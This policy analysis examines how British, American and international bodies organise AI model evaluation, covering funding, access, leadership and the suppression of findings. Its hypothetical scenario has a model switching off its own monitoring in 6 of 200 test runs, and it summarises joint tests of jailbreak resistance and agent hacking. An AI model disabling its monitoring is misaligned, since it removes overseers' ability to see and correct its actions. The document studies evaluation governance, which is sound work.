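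Its access to ministers is as unusual as its budget. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said this was highly uncertain. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. An independent evaluator with the same evidence would probably have waited longer to get ministers' attention.

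Parliament has had less success in getting the institute's attention. Having one body to hold to account is useful only if that body will meet with those overseeing it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet and had then offered a date when members would be away.

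### American plans for a larger evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, meaning the government pays for it under a long-term agreement while a university, company or non-profit runs it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the university Caltech manages, is one example.

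The main reason for this structure is pay. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most federal employees can earn, and senior researchers five times as much or more. A research centre of this kind does not have to follow federal hiring rules. It could also offer researchers more freedom to publish than a company would.

The federation describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have a few dozen researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, roughly one and a half times UK AISI's £66 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up. At the current pace of one release about every two months, a leading developer would release nine models in that time.

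CAISI would oversee the laboratory. The federation cites experts who found that the best sponsors set only "the what" and let the laboratory determine "the how". Under that arrangement, CAISI would be much like a coordinator that controls only priorities and funding, but with one permanent evaluator instead of several competing for work. The federation also acknowledges that the sponsor could take over, since the Energy Department's closer supervision of its laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement.

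The proposed mission is a more serious problem, because the laboratory would both look for security risks in American models and support exports of American AI. A harsh report on a leading American model could make it harder to sell abroad, so the laboratory's managers would have a reason to soften the report.

Congress could enlarge CAISI instead. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June 2026, would write the centre's duties into law and authorise $20 million. House rules prevented the committee from going higher. An earlier draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed $100 million, which is more than UK AISI received in 2025/26.

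More money alone would not give CAISI much influence. Transformer reports that CAISI tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the government forced the company to take the model offline, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over it among themselves. Some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving the centre from Commerce to the Energy, War or State department, partly because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and its own national security resources. A move would put the centre in a more suitable department, but it would not require anyone to act on the centre's findings.

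### A single department of intelligence

The United States has repeatedly considered the same choice for its intelligence agencies. *What should we do with the ODNI?*, a Government Executive commentary by Ronald Sanders, the first personnel chief at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes five options for that office. They range from abolishing it to merging the agencies into one department under a Secretary of National Intelligence.

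The secretary would have "authority, direction, and control" over the agencies, as cabinet secretaries do over their own departments. The secretary could tell the NSA to drop a project and send its engineers to work on satellites, which the DNI cannot do. Sanders compares the idea to the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies.

Congress rejected the merger in 2004, partly because of the military's wartime needs. Sanders thinks it also threatened too many bureaucratic "kingdoms" and would fail again for that reason. He prefers an office that coordinates the agencies and gets them to share information. Congress rejected the merger mainly because of who would lose power, and nobody has tried it, so we can't infer much from its defeat about how well a single department would work.

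The political obstacle is smaller for AI evaluation, at least at first. Britain built its institute from scratch, without taking an agency away from anyone. An American institute would meet the same resistance if it tried to absorb the classified testing that the NSA gained in June 2026. It could not absorb METR or Apollo Research, but it could hire their staff, which would leave fewer people outside government able to check its work.

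### One body to capture and no rival to check it

When a country has one evaluator, whoever controls it decides what the country tests. When the British institute launched in 2023, it was meant to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it and narrowed its focus to security. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle also said that its work would not change. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, as a coordinator would be. But a coordinator's evaluators might have other funders who would pay for work on subjects the coordinator neglected, while the institute's staff depend on the government for all their funding.

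It is harder to say whether ministers would let the institute publish a finding that hurt them. The November letter did not test this, because Burnham welcomed it and is using it to seek an international agreement. Britain also has less reason than the United States to protect the developers, since American companies own the leading ones. CAISI is a warning, because it has the same structure in a country with more at stake, and the White House has stopped its public reports. AP reported in November 2026 that officials had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that it had no permanent director. Some people told AP that this closeness could bring the centre more prominence and money. Closeness to government did so for the British institute, but a prime minister who wanted less attention paid to AI risks could use it to keep the institute quiet.

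A single institute can also repeat its own mistakes without noticing. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. The institute deserves credit for finding and publishing this weakness in a common method, but the example is evidence only about an error it caught.

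A rival evaluator would be useful for checking the estimate that capabilities double every four months, but a full check would require access to Mythos, which no other government outside the United States had. The institute has joint projects with other countries, but partners who share its methods and data may not catch its errors. In Britain, the October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That unit might eventually provide a second opinion on loss of control, which would give the government two evaluators to coordinate.

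### Seventeen days without assured access

Among the institute's weaknesses, events have most directly tested its reliance on voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain American organisations could have it. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official told Politico this was already the policy for every new frontier model.

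The administration reversed the request after 17 days. The institute still had some access during that time, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. By October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a 17-day delay would use up more than half of a 30-day testing period, and the institute could do little except ask ministers to negotiate. After access returned, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

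The institute's size, skill and standing with the prime minister had not protected its access. A coordinator with evaluators in several countries could at least have asked an American one to run the tests, if the developer agreed. A British law could require developers to share any model they sell in Britain, but complying with it might conflict with instructions from the American government. A single American institute would not have to worry about a foreign government blocking its access, but it would still need a law to deal with a developer that refused to share its models.

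## Networks of evaluators with no common budget

UK AISI and CAISI already belong to a network of ten public evaluators that has no common budget for testing and in which nobody can tell a member what to test. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

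### The case for agreement among equals

Without a common budget, members cannot use money to threaten one another. If South Korea's institute publishes a result that embarrasses Britain, the British government cannot cut the institute's grant. There is also no shared account to freeze, as the White House froze the funds of CIGIE, the council of inspectors general.

The network has continued its joint tests despite the partial withdrawal of its most powerful member, the United States, which helped lead the first test, only commented on the second and took no part in the third. The other nine members went ahead with the third test, and it was their largest. A coordinator funded mainly by the United States might have had to cancel the third test.

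Members also keep their own mandates. In 2025 CAISI turned towards competitiveness and foreign threats, while Kenya wanted to test whether AI agents would help with fraud. A coordinator with a single ranked list of priorities would have had to put one member's concerns above the other's.

Small groups of members can start work without anyone's approval. After the third joint test suggested that AI agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes studied the problem in 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. They contributed equally to the study, which they published as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

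*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the international AI summits and argues for more shared science of this kind. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups.

### Three joint tests

In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to compare methods, since the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

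The mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three teams had used the same general prompting strategy. An institute working alone would have had no other score to compare with its own, and so less reason to doubt it. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Once they had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. In reading comprehension, the American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions.

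Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the February 2025 exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

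The United Kingdom ran the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, which included 130,000 runs of a benchmark contributed by France. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results of either part as a judgment on whether a model is safe to release.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the United Kingdom those on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages. The stronger of two models passed 46 percent on average and the weaker one 23 percent. These figures understate how often the agents behaved safely, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task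 or could not carry it out.

For the hacking tests, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each. One of the two task sets used software published by CAISI, a US agency, although the United States did not take part. Doubling the computing allowance barely changed the results, but Seah and colleagues caution that it might matter for more capable models. They also found signs of faulty test environments in 13 to 40 percent of failures. In one task, the prompt named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

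The joint tests have improved members' methods but have not led members to divide up the work of testing new models. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole network up to October 2026, a period in which developers released dozens of models.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in each exercise from the published reports, producing 29 records. They split design authority into two levels. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. An institute with content authority supplies tasks, data or translations under someone else's rules. In these records, infrastructure authority mostly depends on whether an institute ran models itself.

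| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Helped with analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | Not documented | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
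| France | Not documented | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translated and analysed | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Helped with analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| Kenya | Not documented | Helped with analysis | Designed new parts |

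Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya gained authority over the content of the tests but not over the infrastructure for running them. In February 2025 its staff judged and analysed the models' answers in Kiswahili. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran these on its own platform, Moonshot, and set the scoring rules. Australia, France and South Korea also helped with the design in July without leading, and all three ran models.

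National income can't fully explain who ran the models. Canada is much richer than Kenya, but there is no record of either country running them. Canada translated and analysed tests in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to interpret the hacking results. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests in July that others had designed.

In the July fraud and leakage tests, the automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the judges, though they do not claim this caused the errors. Kenya had some power over the results, because the official pass rates came from human reviewers and Kenyan staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers, but those staff had to follow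 Singapore's guide.

The link that Adan and colleagues found between infrastructure and independence in their African projects warrants caution. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link is, as they acknowledge, "partly built into the definitions". An institute without computers could not score highly on their scale even if nobody had ever interfered with its conclusions.

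They also relied on documents, which may omit some of the smaller participants' work. Canada, and perhaps Kenya, may have preferred to specialise in languages. The 29 records describe who did what, and none is evidence that a lead institute changed another member's findings.

Adan and colleagues would have each participant lead the work on at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and receive computing power and model access directly. Participants would also get written terms lasting several years and the right to publish separately and keep using the tools. Kenya's role in July did not fully meet any of these conditions. Meeting them for all ten members would be expensive, and a good reason to have a network is that members can specialise to some extent. A cheaper rule would let every member rerun any test it had helped to build, even if it seldom did so.

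### When equals need a leader

A theory from public administration helps explain why a few institutes took charge. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), Provan and Kenis describe three ways to run a network of independent organisations. The members can govern it together, one member can lead it, or they can set up a separate administrator that does none of the network's ordinary work. Provan and Kenis expect each form to suit different conditions.

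| Condition | Shared governance | Lead member | Separate administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread | Concentrated on the leader | Moderately widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for skills at network level | Low | Moderate | High |

Shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members. A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to agree, which is 3 pairs for the three institutes in the pilot and 45 for all ten. If one member leads, the other nine each need to deal only with the leader. Provan and Kenis also warn that members who share governance tire of meetings and leave the work to a few, which gradually centralises control. A leader saves time, but the others may lose interest if the work mainly serves the leader's goals.

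By this rule of thumb, the AI network is too large for purely shared governance, and its members disagree about goals. Its joint tests also need close coordination. In July, for example, a simulated tool's new name had to appear in every task that used the tool. Members divided the analysis among themselves, and the report's summary mixes up which of two models got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers. A single editor responsible for the whole report might have caught the error.

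The network has had lead members since its first test. The United Kingdom is its coordinator in 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK will lead the drafting of more detailed guidance based on practices members have agreed on. Because UK AISI also tests models, it is a lead member rather than a separate administrator. The Director of National Intelligence, who runs no agency, is closer to an administrator, but has far more power over money than Provan and Kenis require of one.

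Their theory is useful as a checklist, but the evidence for it is limited. *Modes of network governance revisited* (Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the theory, about 85 percent of them case studies, and concluded that researchers still lack systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions.

### The American taskforce

The United States has a network of its own, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with CAISI as its lead member. It brings together agencies with knowledge that the Commerce Department lacks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024:

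- the Department of Defense, including the NSA;
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, one of which was the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as PNNL (2024) announced;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members contribute their own experts, equipment and money. This arrangement suits subjects such as nuclear weapons, where an evaluator may need secret knowledge to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous.

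NIST said that the taskforce's members would develop new tests, assess risks together and carry out joint red-teaming. It has not credited the taskforce with any specific result. In May 2026 Edwards reported more than 40 evaluations by CAISI, but it is unclear how many involved other agencies. Some of the taskforce's work is probably classified, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that it has achieved little. Without published results, though, nobody outside government can judge whether the taskforce works.

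Chairing the TRAINS taskforce did not give CAISI authority over the other members. President Trump's order of June 2026 let the director of the NSA, another member, decide which models the classified hacking tests would cover. Unlike the international network, TRAINS answers to a president who can settle such questions.

### A consortium with developers inside

*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023) proposed a different kind of network, made up of AI developers and outside evaluators. The network was meant to address too little variety among evaluators, poor allocation of effort, and competition that drives standards down.

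The government network has made progress mainly on the first of these, by bringing in evaluators from ten jurisdictions. Members choose whether to join each exercise, so an important risk can still go untested. The network has little influence over competition among private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, because they are not members.

Developers in a consortium could agree on common terms of access for every evaluator, which no government institute can arrange alone, but they would also gain a say in what the evaluators test. On Provan and Kenis's criteria, a large consortium would need a separate administrator, but low trust between rival companies would favour a lead member. The most likely leader would be a big developer, so an administrator would be safer even if it took longer to win the members' trust.

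The United States has tried a looser version. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium to get advice on measuring AI safety, and it grew from about 200 organisations to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This suggests that recruiting members is easier than building a record of results. But the group advises on standards and does not assign evaluations, so it provides little evidence about whether the 2023 proposal would work.

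### Control without a purse

Suppose the three imaginary evaluators each get about $33 million a year from separate sources and have no coordinator. A developer again announces a release in 30 days and gives only the cyber evaluator the version without guardrails. The cyber evaluator also owns the most computers, so it offers to run the other two evaluators' tests. The loss-of-control evaluator sends its tasks and gets back transcripts of 200 runs. In 6 of them, the model switches off its own monitoring.

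The loss-of-control evaluator can publish this without risking a grant or waiting for a joint summary. But it needs more runs to find out why the model did it, and the cyber evaluator decides whether to provide them. The cyber evaluator may refuse because it is busy, or because it fears that the developer will withdraw access if its computers produce another embarrassing result. The cyber evaluator now has some control over the other evaluator's work, which it never asked for, and the developer has gained influence over both.

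How much control passes this way depends on the model. Most of the models in the joint tests were open-weight, and Vij and colleagues made their test data available through Moonshot, which is also open. A member unhappy with Singapore's work could download the models and data and repeat it, paying only for computing power and staff. No member can do this with a closed model such as Mythos. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI for 17 days, Britain's computing power could not replace that access, and other members had no right to share theirs.

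Removing the common budget removes the threat of a withdrawn grant, but whoever owns the computers or decides who can use the models keeps much of the practical control. The members could limit that control by agreeing that whoever writes a test owns its logs and may have it rerun. They could also negotiate access to models for the whole network, though developers and governments would have to consent. Kenya would still need computers to use these rights without Singapore's help. If the other members paid for them, they would create a small common budget and would need to make the grant hard to take back.

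## Does control of money and priorities bend the findings?

A coordinator can influence what the public learns from a test without interfering in the test itself. It could choose the questions, threaten not to renew a grant, withhold access to models or secret information, classify or delay the results, or replace the evaluator's leaders. Control of priorities and funding allows only the first two, and the rest require other powers. In two recent American disputes, one over an intelligence assessment and the other over CAISI, officials mostly relied on those other powers.

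### Choosing the questions

An evaluator can report every result honestly and still leave the public with a false picture if nobody asks it to test for the worst risk. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and made it an agency for safety evaluations. He wanted NIST to write standards and improve measurement so that companies could then run whatever evaluations they liked. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he objected in particular to tests for existential risk, the danger AI poses to humanity as a whole.

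He makes a good case for standards, since the governments' joint tests showed how far two teams' scores can differ without a common method. But a government that leaves testing to industry will learn less about risks that industry would rather not examine.

CAISI's work changed less than the speeches suggested. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* nevertheless found its main role much the same. The centre's mission, as stated on NIST's page, is now to focus on "demonstrable risks". That is sensible on a small budget, but the first test for a new risk is often meant to find out whether anyone can demonstrate it. Staff may therefore struggle to justify looking for a risk that nobody has yet observed.

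A coordinator could reduce this problem by publishing which risks it decides not to fund tests for, along with those it does. Another funder could then pay for the missing tests, and readers would be less likely to assume that a risk with no reported findings had been tested.

### The price of an awkward result

Suppose the loss-of-control evaluator from the earlier example depends on the coordinator for $30 million a year and has seen a model switch off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 runs. It could report exactly that, or it could write that "monitoring anomalies occurred in 3 percent of runs", which is also true but less likely to embarrass the coordinator.

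The following calculation uses invented figures for illustration. Let *p* be the amount by which plain wording raises the chance of losing the grant, and *G* the money at stake. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches the evaluator softening the result, and *C* the cost to the evaluator if caught. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the result whenever *pG* exceeded *qC*.

If plain wording makes losing the $30 million grant 20 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million. If a scandal would cost three years' income, or $90 million, and the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the expected cost of softening the wording is $4.5 million. Softening therefore pays unless the chance of being caught is above about 6.7 percent.

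| Arrangement | Expected loss from plain wording | Expected cost of softening |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grant, one funder | $6 million | $4.5 million |
| Closer review doubles the chance of being caught to 10 percent | $6 million | $9 million |
| The coordinator provides only a third of the evaluator's income | $2 million | $4.5 million |
| First year of a five-year grant; *p* falls to 1 point because officials will have moved on by renewal | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
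| Last year of a five-year grant; *p* is 20 points again | $30 million | $4.5 million |

Using several funders helps because it reduces how much funding the coordinator can take away, while a scandal would still drive off all of them. Long grants are less reliable because they protect the evaluator only in the early years. In the last year, it stands to lose a new grant of $150 million. A rolling grant would avoid this problem because the coordinator would decide each year whether to add one more year to the end of the grant. The evaluator would then have four years to replace a missing $30 million, and with a 50% chance of doing so, its expected loss would be $3 million.

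A repeat test would not catch this kind of softening, because it would find the same 3 percent. A reviewer would have to compare the report with the transcripts.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. Most evaluators care about more than money, and they may soften a sentence without noticing. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest when researchers changed who paid them and checked their work, so the incentive to please whoever pays is real, at least among commercial auditors.

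### Access, secrecy and delay

A security rule can exclude evaluators even when no one has criticised their work. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. On its face, the restriction covered foreign institutes and non-citizens working for American evaluators.

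Intelligence chiefs can do something similar to individuals by revoking their security clearances. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that the DNI's office did this to 37 officers in August 2025, including one who was undercover. Curlee is a former CIA analyst and Feinberg a former FBI agent, and both are severe critics of the office's recent leaders. An analyst without a clearance cannot read the evidence, so revocation can end a career almost as surely as dismissal. The DNI can also use it against people in agencies where the DNI has no power to fire anyone. An AI coordinator that vetted testers for classified work would have the same power over them.

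The White House has kept its framework for testing advanced models secret. Semafor reported that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Two of the companies being tested therefore know something about the criteria, while outside evaluators and the public do not. As of early August 2026, the administration had completed the framework on time but had not announced what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

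Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records, and the government produced 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports that almost everything in them was blacked out. He learned little from reading them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

There are good reasons to keep test questions and dangerous results secret, but they apply less to the criteria. A developer could train its model on published questions and inflate the score. Semafor's columnist argued that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private, and that there may not be much of a method to hide yet. But if the criteria are secret, nobody outside can tell whether officials held two companies to the same standard or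 relaxed it for one of them.

On August 3, five Democratic senators made a commercial argument against the secrecy, warning that customers might switch to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without explanation. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a public framework in law. The copy from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) lists six addressees, each in a different office, which suggests that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

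Officials can also suppress findings by not publishing them. Near the end of the Biden administration, NIST finished a study in which outside researchers had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, along with weaknesses in NIST's own guidance. The new administration did not publish the study, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), which attributes the delay to possible conflict with the new policy. The administration's AI Action Plan later called for a similar exercise.

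### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was directing the gang. The National Intelligence Council, a unit of the DNI's office that writes joint assessments for all the intelligence agencies, concluded in a memo dated April 7 that Maduro's government probably was not directing the gang's movement to the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

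The assessment undercut the administration's case in court. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" it, and Gabbard had the chair escorted out when he refused. Emails that later reached the press support the claim that Kent pressed the chair. Kent questioned the council's reasoning, but he also asked for changes so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

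A freedom of information request made the memo public in early May. About a week later, Gabbard removed the acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and unnamed officials accused Collins of bias against Trump. An intelligence chief must deal with analysts who slant their work, and the FBI's partial dissent shows the question was open to argument. But Kent's concern about the document's political use makes the official explanation harder to accept.

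The council kept its conclusion, which anyone can now read. The removals probably had more effect on later analysts who reached unwelcome conclusions, though nobody can measure how many assessments became milder as a result.

More dismissals followed in 2026, after Gabbard resigned and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no intelligence experience, the acting director. Curlee and Feinberg report that Pulte dismissed the official who oversaw the council and at least 21 of its career staff. They call this the near-liquidation of the country's most senior analytic body, but they do not connect it to any particular assessment. Some of the cuts may reflect a wish to shrink the office, which the Senate Intelligence Committee also supported in its May 2026 bill.

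Gabbard and Pulte could act quickly because the council's staff, unlike the CIA's analysts, worked for them. If an AI coordinator had its own staff write a joint summary of three evaluators' results, that summary would be equally vulnerable.

### CAISI's leaders and its reports

Three people headed CAISI between April and July 2026. The first, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. There was a legitimate reason for concern, since an evaluator should not judge a recent employer, but Burns could have kept the job and stayed out of tests on Anthropic's models.

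His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason. In a later letter, Representative Ro Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall too, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held the post in November.

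The restrictions on publishing began in May, when CAISI followed an instruction to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the president's order of June 2. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times attributes both instructions to unnamed people familiar with the matter. In the statement it quotes, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but neither confirmed nor denied the halt. CAISI continued to test models internally.

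At least two assessments appeared after the halt:

- On July 17 CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of an American model from February.
- On July 23 CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

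American models appeared in these reports only for comparison. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent with their safeguards switched off. They gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Chinese model did so in any. Readers could learn that the American models were far more dangerous attackers, but they couldn't tell from the average which company's model was the most dangerous.

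The June halt does not fully explain this focus on China. The earlier CAISI reports that Senator Ted Budd cited that month, from September 2025 and May 2026, were also about Chinese models. The centre last published detailed pre-release tests of American models in late 2024, under Biden.

By November, according to AP, the centre had stopped publishing its research. Late that month, its web page still listed the GLM-5.2 report under news. This fits AP's account, although the list is incomplete because it omits the later report on Kimi K3.

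Censorship results may have disappeared even from CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to test such models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". In his letter of August 13, Khanna (2026) cited reports that the latest assessments omitted these results. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capability, safeguards and security, but not censorship. CAISI may have dropped the tests, run them without publishing the results, or lacked the time.

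Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why the directors had left and why officials had blocked the reports. An answer would have been unusual. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) adds that the department had not produced a single document. Khanna and Lofgren are both in the House minority, which cannot issue subpoenas on its own.

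In November two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Trump had also put Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, so the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies now has a leading role in AI policy.

The administration's best argument for these changes is security, because a report on an American model's hacking abilities could help an attacker decide which model to steal or misuse. Budd, a Republican, accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and that foreign governments posed a real threat. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because companies and researchers use its results. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) also praises CAISI for warning businesses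 away from unsafe Chinese models.

Security alone doesn't easily explain publishing reports only on Chinese models. A developer can repair the safeguards of a closed American model before a report appears, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Public warnings about such models are still useful, but they also help American companies compete, which may be part of the reason the warnings continued.

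In November the arrangement was still too new to have changed the centre's budget, so it was unclear whether closeness to the White House would bring the prominence and money that had been hoped for. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a security matter gives the executive more discretion and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

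OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. The company may respect the centre's expertise, but it also has reason to prefer CAISI to security officials, because they might delay a release and CAISI cannot.

### Which powers did the damage

| Event | Power | What supports the account |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the intelligence council's acting chair, May 2025 | Appointments | Gabbard's office confirmed it; the motive is in dispute |
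| Dismissal of at least 21 council staff, 2026 | Appointments | Curlee and Feinberg's account; no known link to a finding |
| Burns's departure from CAISI, April 2026 | Appointments | The departure is public; the reason comes from press reports |
| Fall's departure, July 2026 | Possibly appointments | The Commerce Department confirmed it; no reason given |
| Removal of CAISI's announcement, May 2026 | Publication | The page disappeared; unnamed sources say the White House ordered it |
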